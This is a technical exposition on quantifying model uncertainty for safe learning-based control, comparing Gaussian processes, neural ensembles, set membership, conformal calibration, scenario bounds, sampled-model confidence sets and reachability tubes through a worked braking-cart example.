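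Suppose five networks predict the cart's deceleration at 10 m/s as 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5. The first four output a noise variance of 0.04 and the last one 0.09. The average noise variance is 0.05 and the means have a variance of 0.02, so about 29% of the total variance is uncertainty that more tests could remove. The means should lie close together at speeds where the cart has made many stops, and they usually spread out where it has made none, because the data don't constrain the networks there.

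Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use a slightly different average. They average the inverses of the noise variances and invert the result, which gives 0.045 here. They also give networks with a smaller variance more weight in the mean, which becomes 4.275. They measure certainty by the share of noise in the total variance, about 69% here, which approaches 100% as the networks' means get closer together. Their planner may use only states and actions for which this share, averaged over the components of the state, is above a chosen threshold, so it can't exploit predictions in regions where the model has little support.

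An ensemble has no equivalent of the β theorem. All the networks learn from the same data and usually have the same structure, so they can make similar errors and agree closely on a wrong prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their predicted sets contain every state the real system can reach, but only if, within the region where low disagreement marks the model as certain, no network underestimates the noise and the mean prediction has negligible bias. The proof therefore assumes that low disagreement means low error, which is what an engineer would want to verify. The researchers say that a suitable choice of initial variances can enforce the noise condition, and that the bias condition typically holds if the networks are large enough.

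The experimental evidence is encouraging but indirect. Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble to control a remote-controlled race car at 60 Hz, with 45 numbers describing its recent states. The car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. When the safety constraint had to hold for every member of the ensemble, the car stayed within its collision limit throughout training. When the constraint applied only to the ensemble's mean, the car lost more energy in collisions. The spread therefore contained useful information about danger, at least over three training runs that began with a model trained on real driving data. The results don't show how often the true next state fell inside a stated interval, which an engineer would need to know to call the ensemble calibrated.

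### Set membership

Set membership needs no probabilities. The engineer states a model with unknown parameters θ and a limit ε that the noise never exceeds, and keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data:

Θ = {θ : |yᵢ − f_θ(zᵢ)| ≤ ε for every test i}.

In the cart example, the brake strength b is constant, and each test measures it with an error of at most 0.3 m/s². A first measurement of 4.5 puts b between 4.2 and 4.8, and a second of 4.2 puts it between 3.9 and 4.5. If these assumptions are true, b must lie in the overlap, 4.2 to 4.5. The planner uses the lower end, 4.2.

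The method can also reveal that an assumption is false. If a third test measures 4.9, that test allows only values of b from 4.6 to 5.2, and no value fits all three tests. Either the noise exceeds 0.3 or the brake strength isn't constant. A Gaussian process with fixed settings would shift its mean in response to the same measurement, without signaling that an assumption had failed.

Engineers can't choose a small noise limit ε just to get a small set, because a limit that is too low makes the guarantee false, possibly without producing a contradiction. A limit that is too high is safe but keeps the set larger than necessary, however many tests the cart makes. If the errors never exceed 0.2 and the engineer assumes 0.3, the range for b always extends at least 0.1 on each side of the true value.

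When the unknown is a function, a limit on its slope can replace the parametric model. Suppose the deceleration changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Then a measurement yᵢ at zᵢ guarantees that

f(z) ≥ yᵢ − ε − L‖z − zᵢ‖.

With L = 0.1 m/s² per m/s, a measurement of 4.5 at 8 m/s guarantees at least 4.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 4.0 at 10 m/s. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses this inequality to decide which settings are safe to try, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose the most useful of them. A wrong kernel or β then makes the search less efficient but can't make it unsafe. The argument for the change is that engineers can often judge how fast a quantity may vary but have no intuition for an RKHS norm. They still need a value for L before the first test, because estimating L from tests would require tests already known to be safe.

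*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) combines bounded noise with the kernel assumption to derive a bound for functions with several outputs. The bound holds with certainty and is tight under its assumptions. It has the same structure as a Gaussian process confidence bound, so a planner designed for one can easily use the other. Teutsch and colleagues object that deterministic bounds tend to be too conservative. Even a tight bound has to allow for every measurement error taking its worst value in the same direction, which almost never happens with independent noise.

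### Split conformal calibration

Each of these estimates depends on a hard-to-check assumption about B, the meaning of disagreement, or the noise limit. Split conformal calibration avoids these assumptions by measuring the finished model's errors directly. The engineer trains the model on one part of the data and uses the rest only to record how wrong its predictions are.

Suppose the engineer holds back 99 stops and records how much further the cart went than predicted in each. The margin is the 95th smallest of these overshoots. The stops must be exchangeable, meaning that the 99 held-out stops and the next one are equally probable in any order. The next overshoot is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95 and therefore no larger than the margin. This probability does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or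 the quality of the model, although a poor model produces large errors and therefore a wide margin.

In general, the margin is the kth smallest of the n held-out errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 errors and δ = 5%, k is 19, so the margin is the largest error. With 18 errors, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so no finite margin has the guarantee. Small failure probabilities require a lot of data for the same reason. At the factory's δ of 0.0008%, a conformal margin requires at least 124,999 held-out stops, about as many as the cart makes in ten years.

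The 95% is an average over both the held-out data and the next stop. Once the engineer has chosen the margin, its true coverage is fixed, but it could be 93% or 97%. With 99 held-out stops, the chance that it is below 90% is about one in 40. More held-out stops make this less likely.

Exchangeability is a restrictive assumption for a controller. If the brakes heat up during a stop, its consecutive steps are not exchangeable, so each held-out item should be a whole run. A new controller may also drive faster than the one that collected the data, in which case the old errors no longer represent the new ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses a version of conformal prediction that adjusts its bounds as results arrive, because any fixed choice of B leaves SafeOpt without a formal guarantee.

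A constant margin is also wasteful if the model is accurate at some speeds and poor at others. The engineer can instead divide each held-out error by the model's standard deviation at that input and take the 95th smallest ratio. This ratio serves as β, but it comes from measured errors rather than a theorem or habit. It works with a Gaussian process or an ensemble, and gives a wider margin where the model is less certain. However, its guarantee covers one new run drawn like the old ones, not every input a planner might pick.

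### Choosing a method

| | Gaussian process | Neural ensemble | Set membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Suitable kernel, known B, known noise level | Little disagreement means little error | Correct model form or slope limit, known noise limit |
| Data | Useful after a few tests; computing time grows as N³ | Needs many tests; handles large data sets | Useful after a few tests |
| Dimension | Best with few variables | Works with many, such as the race car's 45 | Best with few parameters or few variables |
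| Guarantee | All inputs at once, with probability 1 − δ | None without further assumptions | Certain if the assumptions hold |

For a cart with one unknown constant and a sensor of known accuracy, set membership is the natural choice because it takes only a few subtractions and its answer is certain. If the brake strength varies with speed in an unknown but smooth way, a Gaussian process gives a better estimate, and the slope limit is a more defensible basis for safety than a guessed B. For a robot with dozens of variables, an ensemble is nearly the only option, and its standard deviations should be conformally calibrated before they are used to set a margin.

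## Using a finite set of sampled models as the confidence set

The confidence bounds of a Gaussian process admit infinitely many models, so a planner cannot test a plan on all of them. Many controllers therefore use a finite set, perhaps five or thirty models, and accept a plan only if it is safe under every one. The models may be the networks of an ensemble or functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that searches for one sequence of actions, predicts a separate trajectory for each sampled model, and requires all the trajectories to meet the constraints. The paper's safety proof covers a planner that checks every model within the confidence bounds. The finite sample only approximates that planner, so its safety depends on how many models are sampled.

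Suppose the cart's brake strength is constant again, and is 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.7 m/s² in five sampled models. The highest speeds from which these carts can stop in 10 m are 9.38, 9.70, 10.00, 10.20 and 10.68 m/s. A plan that is safe under every model can therefore go no faster than 9.38 m/s when the cart has 10 m left to stop. The model with the weakest brakes sets this limit, and removing the other four wouldn't change it.

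### The chance that the truth is worse than every model

The cap fails if the real brakes are weaker than 4.4. If the true strength and the five members are exchangeable draws, each of the six numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the true strength is lowest with probability 1/6, or 16.7%. With M members the probability is 1/(M + 1), which is 5% for 19 members and 3.2% for 30. This is the ranking argument from split conformal calibration, with models in place of held-out errors, and it needs just as many draws for small probabilities. The factory's 0.0008% again requires 124,999.

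Exchangeability is plausible if the five numbers are the measured brake strengths of five other carts from the same production line. It also holds for a Bayesian engineer who draws the members from the posterior and believes that the posterior describes the truth. It has no such basis for five neural networks, because the real brake strength does not come from the training process that produced their predictions. If all the test stops were on dry concrete, all five networks may predict about 5 m/s² on a wet ramp where the true value is 3 m/s².

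The argument also holds only if the models rank from safe to dangerous in the same order for every plan. Weak brakes are always worse for a cart approaching a wall, but a car that turns more sharply than expected is in danger only when the obstacle is on the inside of the bend. The planner chooses its plan after seeing the sampled models, so it may find one that is safe for these M models and no others.

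The test can miss a failure if the wall in the example is replaced by a level crossing between 9 and 11 m, on which the cart must not stop. Under full braking from 10 m/s, the model with b = 5.7 stops at 8.8 m and the one with b = 4.4 stops at 11.4 m. If the ensemble contained only these two models, full braking would pass the test, but a cart with b = 5 would stop in the middle of the crossing.

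### The scenario approach

The figure of 1/(M + 1) is an average over all the samples that the engineer might have drawn. Five unusually strong carts would give a cap that is too high for much of the factory. The scenario approach, which dates from a 2006 paper by Calafiore and Campi, treats the two risks separately. Let ε be the share of carts for which the plan may fail, and β the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample. (Neither is related to the noise limit ε or the scaling factor β of the previous section.)

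For the cart's speed cap, the derivation takes three steps. Let q be the brake strength that a share ε of all carts fall below. The cap fails for more than this share only if every sampled cart has brakes stronger than q. Each sample does so with probability 1 − ε, so all N do with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the requirement is

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

For ε = 5% and β = 0.1%, this gives N = 135. With only 30 samples, the chance that the cap fails for more than 5% of carts is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, even though the average failure probability is 3.2%. Reducing β tenfold, to 0.01%, adds only 45 samples to the original 135, while reducing ε tenfold, to 0.5%, raises N to 1,379.

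This version of the bound is for a convex problem with one decision variable. Here that variable is the speed cap, and each sample rules out all speeds above some value, so a single sample, the one with the lowest limit, decides the answer. When a plan has more free variables, several samples can determine it together, and more samples are required. In a convex problem, any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Steering around an obstacle is not convex, because the average of passing on the left and passing on the right goes straight through it. For such problems, scenario arguments typically give a guarantee only after the planner has computed its solution (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*).

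Some planners use scenarios to estimate the expected cost rather than to guarantee safety. In *Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control under State- and Input-dependent Uncertainty*, Bonzanini, Paulson and Mesbah branch the prediction at each step over a few values of a Gaussian process model's error, chosen to make that estimate accurate. A finite number of branches doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold, so they add a separate check that replaces the planned action with the nearest provably safe one.

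The main limitation of the scenario bound is that it assumes the true model and the samples come from the same distribution. Suppose the engineer draws brake strengths from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, but the actual cart has b = 4. Each draw has a 2.3% chance of being at least that weak, so it takes 131 draws to have a 95% chance of including one. If the cart has b = 3.5, it takes 2,218 draws, and for b = 3 about 95,000. Even if the engineer applied the scenario bound's formula correctly, almost certainly none of its 135 samples would be as weak as the cart with b = 3.

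### How many samples bring one close to the truth

The 2025 paper by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues drops the assumption that the true function is a random draw. The function is fixed and only has to satisfy the condition behind the Gaussian process bounds of the previous section, an RKHS norm of at most B. They then ask how many functions an engineer must draw from the posterior so that at least one stays within ε of the truth at every input. In this theorem, ε is a distance, measured in m/s² for the cart.

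The derivation starts with the small-ball probability, which is the probability that a function drawn from the zero-mean prior stays between −ε and ε everywhere. Prajapat and colleagues write it as e^(−φ(ε)), so φ(ε) grows as ε shrinks. A draw from the posterior stays within ε of the posterior mean with at least this probability, because data only concentrate the draws.

The true function usually differs from the posterior mean by some h. The second step bounds how much this shift lowers the probability, and is easiest to see for a single number with a standard normal distribution. The density at h + u is the density at u multiplied by e^(−h²/2) · e^(−hu). Each u between −ε and ε can be paired with −u, and the average of e^(−hu) and e^(hu) is at least 1. The interval of width 2ε around h therefore has at least e^(−h²/2) times the probability of the interval of the same width around zero.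 For functions, the same inequality holds with |h| replaced by the RKHS norm of h under the posterior kernel.

Nobody knows h, so the third step replaces half its squared norm with an upper bound C. The engineer can compute C from the tests, the noise level and B, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2. One draw is then ε-close to the truth with probability at least

p = e^(−(C + φ(ε))).

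The draws are independent, so all N miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to δ/2 and solving for N gives

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^(−(C + φ(ε)))).

By the union bound, at least one sample is ε-close with probability at least 1 − δ, or 0.95 for δ = 0.05.

| C + φ(ε) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 550 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |
| 15 | about 12 million |

Any of the samples could be the one close to the true model, so the planner has to make the plan safe under all of them, with an extra margin for the distance ε. If the five brake models came with such a guarantee at ε = 0.1, the planner would use b = 4.3 instead of 4.4, and the speed cap would fall from 9.38 to 9.27 m/s. The guarantee also covers the level crossing, where the true model now has to lie within ε of one of the samples and can't be halfway between two.

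Reducing δ from 5% to 0.0008% multiplies the number of samples by only 3.4, because δ enters through its logarithm. The exponent has a larger effect, since each unit added to it multiplies the number by e, about 2.7. If the engineer draws from the prior instead of the posterior, C is B²/2. This adds 0.5 to the exponent for B = 1, but 50 for B = 10, which requires more than 10²¹ samples. Choosing a large B as a precaution is therefore no more practical with sampled models than it was with β.

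The contributions of unknown components of the dynamics also add up in the exponent. A system with three unknown functions that each contribute 5 has a total of 15 and needs 12 million samples, compared with 550 for one function. The distance ε matters most for rough functions. For the squared-exponential kernel, φ(ε) grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε). For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound on φ(ε) is proportional to (1/ε)^(d/ν), where d is the number of inputs and ν measures smoothness.

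In favourable cases, the number of samples needed is small. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a pendulum with one unknown function, 36 earlier measurements and very little noise, and found that 70 samples were enough for ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.1%. In the bounded-noise version of the formula, which has δ where the general one has δ/2, 70 samples correspond to C + φ(ε) of about 2.4, so each draw had roughly a 9% chance of being close. They estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many draws fell within ε of the mean, so the stated 99.9% depends on that estimate as well as on B.

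Even 70 models slowed the planner to about 105 ms per optimisation step on a graphics card, while the simulated pendulum needs a new action every 15 ms. In a second simulation, where a car with three unknown functions changed lanes, the researchers tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. More samples gave a smaller ε and a narrower range of predicted positions, but beyond a certain number ε hardly shrank.

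### A cost budget under every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues apply this result to reinforcement learning with a cost budget. Let J(π, f) be the expected total cost of a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to each state, when the dynamics are f. The true dynamics f* are unknown, and the goal is J(π, f*) ≤ d. The algorithm draws M functions f¹, …, f^M and allows only policies with

J(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every m = 1, …, M, where Δ = ζ√dₓ · T²C_max/σ_w.

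ζ is the distance within which one sample lies from the truth, dₓ is the number of state components, T is the number of steps, C_max is the largest possible cost of one step, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. So the constraint is tightened on the cost budget and not on the position of the wall.

With enough samples, one of them is within ζ of the truth in every component, so its predicted next state is at most ζ√dₓ from the true model's. Both next states receive the same Gaussian noise, which makes their distributions overlap. The remaining cost is between 0 and TC_max so, by a lemma about overlapping Gaussians, its expected value differs between the two models by at most TC_max · ζ√dₓ/σ_w. Summing this bound over the T steps gives Δ, so the true cost is at most the close sample's cost plus Δ. The policy keeps every sample's cost below d − Δ, so the true cost is at most d.

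The guarantee holds for all training episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that no sample is close to the true model, and the other covers the chance that the Gaussian process bounds fail, which the algorithm uses to clip the samples as data arrive. The guarantee also requires at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every initially plausible model. An individual run may still exceed the cost budget d.

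The factor T² makes the rule hard to satisfy. In the cart's 20-step stop, with two state components, noise of 0.05 in each and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, keeping Δ below the earlier budget of 0.05 requires ζ to be less than 0.0000044. One of the sampled models must therefore predict the next position to within about four thousandths of a millimetre, wherever the cart is and whatever action it takes. Drawing a model that accurate would take an enormous number of samples.

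### What the experiments used

In their experiments with Gaussian process models, Vignola and colleagues drew 30 samples, far fewer than the theorem requires. They tested two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its angular speed, and swinging up a pole on a cart with a limit on how far the cart moves from the centre. Over five training runs per task, the algorithm satisfied the constraint in every episode and reached nearly optimal rewards. A version that applied the constraint only to the posterior mean violated it in both tasks.

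These main runs also departed from the theory because the planner drew a new random model error at every predicted step, whereas the proof assumes that each sample is one fixed function for the whole prediction. The researchers ran additional versions with fixed functions. They saw no constraint violations when they drew the functions once from the prior. When they redrew the functions from the posterior before each episode, they saw a small violation on the cart task, where the worst evaluation trajectory exceeded the limit of 1.5 by an average of 0.025 across the five training runs.

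The algorithm was compared with ActSafe, an earlier method that tightens the constraint according to the model's estimated uncertainty. With the same number of samples, the new algorithm needed less tightening to stay safe. One would expect this if the spread of the samples already provides part of the margin.

The race car experiment described in the previous section used five neural networks. The car began with a model trained on 25,000 transitions (a state, an action and the next state) recorded from a safe but suboptimal policy. It then learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed the car to brush against the tyres. The comparison version started from the same model and data but averaged the five predicted costs, so its higher collision costs can be attributed to the averaging. Three seeds give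 only weak evidence about rare failures, since even 225 independent episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of 1.3%.

The simulations with neural networks were more extensive, covering five tasks with 25 training runs each. The version that enforced the constraint under all five networks satisfied it throughout and performed the tasks about as well as the version that used the mean. In one task, again a pole on a cart, the researchers varied the number of networks. Five were enough for safety during learning, and larger ensembles satisfied the constraint by a wider margin, with slightly lower rewards.

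Thirty samples are too few for the theorem to apply even loosely. For δ = 5%, 30 prior draws suffice only if the exponent is at most 2.35. With two state components and B = 1, that leaves a φ(ζ) of 0.68 per component, meaning that a random draw stays within ζ everywhere about half the time. ζ must then be at least 0.69 prior standard deviations. Even if the prior standard deviation is only as large as the noise, Δ for a 20-step run is nearly 20 times the run's largest possible total cost, so no policy could meet the constraint.

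A more likely reason for the good results is that the theorem's condition is stronger than a plan needs. The theorem requires one sample to match the true function at every input, even for the worst-case function with norm B. But a plan is safe if one sample is at least as dangerous as the true function along the states the plan visits, as with the cart's weakest brake model. This weaker condition depends on the task, and nobody has used it to derive how many samples these systems need.

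The neural-network version has no guarantee, however many networks it uses. Vignola and colleagues present it as an empirical heuristic because training an ensemble does not ensure that at least one member is ζ-close to the truth.

### Worst member, quantile, or mean and spread

An engineer can turn an ensemble into a limit in other ways than by planning for its worst member. A quantile rule ignores a chosen share of the most dangerous members. Another rule starts from the ensemble's mean and moves it towards danger by a multiple of the spread. The five brake models have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.49 (dividing by 4, since the mean is itself an estimate), which gives these caps:

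| Rule | Assumed b (m/s²) | Speed cap (m/s) | Chance that the truth is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 10.00 | about 50% |
| Second-weakest member | 4.7 | 9.70 | 33% |
| Weakest member | 4.4 | 9.38 | 16.7% |
| Mean minus 1.645 standard deviations | 4.19 | 9.15 | about 10% |
| Mean minus 2.34 standard deviations | 3.84 | 8.77 | 5% |

All the probabilities assume that the truth and the members are drawn from the same distribution. Those for the mean and for the last two rows also assume that this distribution is normal. The multiplier 1.645 leaves 5% in the tail only when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. When both are estimated from five members, the failure probability doubles, and the correct multiplier, from Student's t-distribution, is 2.34. With 30 members it is 1.73.

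The margin of the worst-member rule grows with the size of the ensemble. For normal draws, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 30 is 2.04 below, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. In the sweep over ensemble sizes, controllers with more networks likewise stayed further from the limit and earned less reward. An engineer who moves to a faster computer and raises M from 30 to 100 makes the controller more cautious, perhaps without intending to.

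A quantile stabilizes as the ensemble grows. The truth falls below the fifth-lowest of 99 members with probability 5%, and below the fiftieth-lowest of 999 with the same probability. Five members are too few to define a 5% quantile, but common statistical software interpolates and returns 4.46 m/s². This value is less cautious than the weakest member, so its failure probability is above 16.7%.

In a plan with many steps, the engineer also has to decide whether to ignore whole models or individual predictions. If the planner drops the worst 5% of predictions separately at each of 20 steps, it may drop different models each time, and the plan could break the limit at some step under every model. If it instead drops the same 5% of models for the entire run, the plan must stay within the limit at every step under the other 95%. The two options differ in the same way as per-step and whole-run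 chance constraints.

The mean-and-spread rule uses every member, so it is less sensitive to a single odd network than the worst-member rule is. But it assumes a shape for the cost distribution, and predicted costs often don't fit a simple one. Suppose a plan avoids the wall under 29 of 30 models and hits it under the last, at a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.033, within a budget of 0.05, but if the last model is right, the cart hits the wall on every run. The worst-member rule rejects this plan, and so does the mean plus two standard deviations, which is 0.40.

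With an ensemble of five networks, it is better to base the margin on the mean and spread, provided that the multiplier is calibrated conformally on held-out runs. A margin based on the worst of the five networks fails with probability one in six even when exchangeability holds. With hundreds of functions sampled from a Gaussian process, requiring safety under every sample has the advantage of being covered by a theorem, provided that the engineer can justify B and that C + φ(ε) is small enough for the available computer.

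## Predicting over many steps and tightening the constraints

A planner starts each prediction from the state it predicted for the previous step. An error in the first step therefore shifts the starting point of the second, which adds an error of its own. The margin at each step has to cover the error accumulated by then, so it usually grows over the course of the plan.

Suppose the cart's model has a brake strength of b = 4.5 m/s², and the true value may be up to 0.5 m/s² higher or lower. After one step of 0.1 seconds, the predicted speed is wrong by at most 0.05 m/s. After 20 steps of full braking, the predicted speed can be wrong by 1 m/s and the predicted position by 0.95 m, because each error in speed adds to the position error at every later step of the plan.

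### Carrying a variance forward

The cheapest method predicts a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ for every future step. It replaces the dynamics f near the predicted state with a straight-line approximation, which turns one normal distribution into another:

μₖ₊₁ = f(μₖ, uₖ),

Σₖ₊₁ = AₖΣₖAₖᵀ + S(μₖ, uₖ).

Aₖ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and S is the variance of a one-step prediction from a Gaussian process or an ensemble. The first term carries the existing uncertainty forward, and the second adds the uncertainty of the new prediction. Applying the Gaussian formula for a single-step margin to Σₖ then gives the margin at each step.

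The linear approximation causes the first of two errors. At b = 5, the cart needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the stopping distance grows at a rate of 2 m per m/s² of lost brake strength. The approximation predicts 12 m for b = 4, but the cart needs 12.5 m. The second error arises because the recursion adds the term S at each step as if the model's errors at different steps were unrelated.

Prajapat and colleagues consider such approximations tractable but say they make safety difficult to ensure. They say the same of moment matching, which computes the mean and variance of the next state more accurately and then again treats the state as normally distributed. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, in which Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues extend their 2018 work, uses approximate propagation only where an error can't cause a crash. Its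 planner computes two trajectories that share the first action. It uses an approximate trajectory to estimate how well the action serves the task, and one with guaranteed error sets to check that the system could still return to a safe region afterwards.

### Errors that repeat at every step

Suppose an unknown drift pushes a system by the same amount at every step, and the engineer's uncertainty about that amount has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 steps, the standard deviation of the total drift is 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. If the planner instead draws a new drift for each step, positive and negative draws partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45.

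Redrawing is correct for grit on the floor, but a planner that redraws the brake strength treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. If the uncertainty about b has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the cart's position after 20 steps has a standard deviation of 0.95 m when b is fixed and 0.25 m when b is redrawn at each step. A margin that only 5% of carts should overshoot would be 0.41 m based on the smaller figure, but about a third of carts would overshoot it.

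When the unknown is a constant b, the engineer can simply add it to the state variables and keep its value the same from step to step. The covariance matrix then records how the errors are related. An unknown function has infinitely many values, so a planner can't list them all as state variables. It can instead sample whole functions and use each one for an entire prediction.

Methods that propagate sets can overestimate the error, because they usually let it take its worst value at each step independently, even when all the errors have the same cause. Suppose a controller tells a cart to move forward 1 m in each of ten steps, then back 1 m in each of the next ten. The cart's wheels are the wrong size, so every movement is too long or too short by the same unknown percentage, at most 10%. The cart can be up to 1 m from its predicted position at the turning point, but it returns exactly to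 where it started. A set that allows a new error at each step has to include wheels that are 10% too large on the way out and 10% too small on the way back, which puts the final position up to 2 m off.

When the cart brakes for a wall, choosing the worst case independently at each step doesn't make the result more conservative. The weakest brakes are the worst case at every step, so both calculations give 0.95 m. If the error bound is correct, the method never underestimates the error. How much it overestimates depends on whether the same error can make the outcome worse at one step and better at another.

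### Tubes made of ellipsoids

Koller and colleagues' guaranteed sets are ellipsoids, which a computer can store as a centre p and a matrix Q:

E(p, Q) = {x : (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1}.

In one dimension, this is the interval from p − √Q to p + √Q. To predict one step, the planner passes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics, which gives another ellipsoid. It then encloses the remaining errors from the approximation and the model's confidence interval in a second ellipsoid, and adds the two.

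The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the planner replaces it with a slightly larger one:

E(p₁, Q₁) ⊕ E(p₂, Q₂) ⊆ E(p₁ + p₂, (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂).

This holds for every c > 0. Choosing c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), minimises the trace of the new matrix. In one dimension this choice gives the exact sum, so intervals with half-widths 3 and 1 give one with half-width 4.

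In two dimensions, the formula usually adds some empty space. For example, one ellipse might extend 3 units along the first axis and 1 along the second, and another 1 and 3. Both shape matrices have trace 10, so c = 1 and the result is a circle of radius √20 = 4.47. The true sum reaches 4.47 along the diagonals but only 4 along the axes, so the circle is 12% too large there. The next step starts from the circle, so the empty space grows along with the real uncertainty.

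The tube's reliability depends on the bounds used to build it. Koller and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the true model error stays within β standard deviations of the estimate over the whole operating time. They also need Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the dynamics can change between nearby states. Their system has no random disturbance, so the tube covers only model error.

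### Lipschitz tubes and the effect of feedback

A simpler tube consists of balls around the predicted states. Let ε be the largest error of a one-step prediction, and let L be a number such that two states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart one step later, under the same action. If the prediction is off by eₖ at step k, the dynamics stretch this to at most Leₖ and the next prediction adds at most ε, so eₖ₊₁ ≤ Leₖ + ε. Starting from e₀ = 0, this gives the radius

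rₖ = ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1ε | 8.8ε | 9.9ε |
| 1.0 | 5ε | 20ε | 50ε |
| 1.1 | 6.1ε | 57ε | 1,164ε |

If L < 1, the radius never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 10ε for L = 0.9. If L > 1, the radius grows exponentially, and the tightened constraints soon leave no room for a long plan.

The bound is also cautious because L is the stretch in the worst direction, but it is used for every direction. For the cart, with position in metres and speed in metres per second, L is about 1.05. An error of 0.05 per step gives a radius of 1.7 after 20 steps, so the tube allows for a position error of 1.7 m when the real maximum is 0.95 m. Using a weighted distance, √(xᵀPx), often helps because the engineer can choose the matrix P to make the measured error grow as slowly as possible.

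Feedback narrows the tube much more. Predicting with a fixed list of actions leaves out the corrections the controller will make as it measures the state at every step. The planner can include part of that correction by writing each action as u = Kx + v, where K is a fixed correction rule and the planner optimises v.

In the one-variable system xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ, L is 1.1 without feedback. With K = −0.2, the system becomes xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + vₖ, so L falls to 0.9 and the radius after 20 steps drops from 57ε to 8.8ε. Since the state may still be up to 8.8ε from its prediction, the planner has to reserve 0.2 × 8.8ε ≈ 1.8ε of the action's range for the feedback correction.

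Feedback can narrow the tube only if the planned braking is below full strength. If the plan uses full braking from the start, the controller cannot brake harder to correct for weak brakes, and the tube is as wide as it would be without feedback.

In their simulations, Prajapat and colleagues choose K and P together, using the derivatives of the sampled models, and get L = 1.0016 for a car and 0.96 for a pendulum. For the car, the radius after 51 steps is 53ε, only slightly more than the 51ε it would be if L were 1.

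### Following each sampled model separately

A planner that predicts a separate trajectory for each sampled model avoids worst-case propagation for most of the epistemic error, because each model stays fixed over the whole prediction. With enough samples, the theorem in the previous section guarantees that one of them is close to the true dynamics. The Lipschitz tube around each trajectory then has to cover only the small remaining distance and the noise. The system could be anywhere in the union of these tubes.

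A function drawn from a Gaussian process has infinitely many values, so a computer cannot store it in full, but the planner only needs the values along the trajectory. It draws the first value, conditions the Gaussian process on it as if it were a noise-free measurement, and then draws the next. If the trajectory returns to an earlier state and action, the planner gets the same value as before. If it drew each value separately from the original posterior, the two values could differ.

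Prajapat and colleagues compared the sampled trajectories with the ellipsoidal tube from Koller and colleagues' 2018 paper. In their simulation, a car made the quick lane change from a standard obstacle-avoidance test over 51 steps of 60 ms, about three seconds. They used 45 noise-free measurements to learn the three unknown functions in the car's model, which describe how heading and steering angle affect its motion. They fixed the steering and acceleration commands in advance, using the true model, so that both methods predicted the same manoeuvre.

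The ellipsoidal tube grew exponentially. It was extremely wide within 14 steps, less than a second into the manoeuvre, and for longer horizons the ellipsoids became too large to compute. The sampled sets covered all 51 steps and became narrower as the number of sampled functions rose from 200 to 20,000 and then to 20 million. With enough samples, the predicted positions fitted within the track. The stated probability that the sets contain the true trajectory was at least 99%.

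Prajapat and colleagues attribute the difference to the ellipsoidal method treating model errors at neighbouring steps as unrelated. The test also suited sampling particularly well because the noise limit was only one millionth, so nearly all the uncertainty was about the fixed functions, which samples represent accurately. In a system with strong noise, both methods would have to propagate that noise as a worst case, and the gap would be smaller. The comparison tested only prediction, without a controller that chose its own commands.

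Vignola and colleagues also used their two swing-up tasks to test whether redrawing the model matters in practice. One version of their planner kept functions from the prior throughout learning, one drew new functions from the posterior before each episode, and one drew a new model error at each predicted step. They trained each version five times per task and evaluated it on five runs per episode.

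| Version | Pendulum: final reward | Pole on cart: final reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions from the prior | −190.3 | −274.8 | None |
| New functions each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | Small, on the cart task |
| New error at each step | −185.5 | −274.8 | None |

Redrawing the functions at each step should understate the uncertainty, yet violations occurred only when the functions stayed fixed for an episode. The violations had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.057 across the five trainings, which is only possible if four trainings had none and one exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. One case doesn't show that fixed functions are more dangerous. The redrawing version earned slightly more on the pendulum task, as expected from a less cautious planner, but five trainings are too few to establish that difference either.

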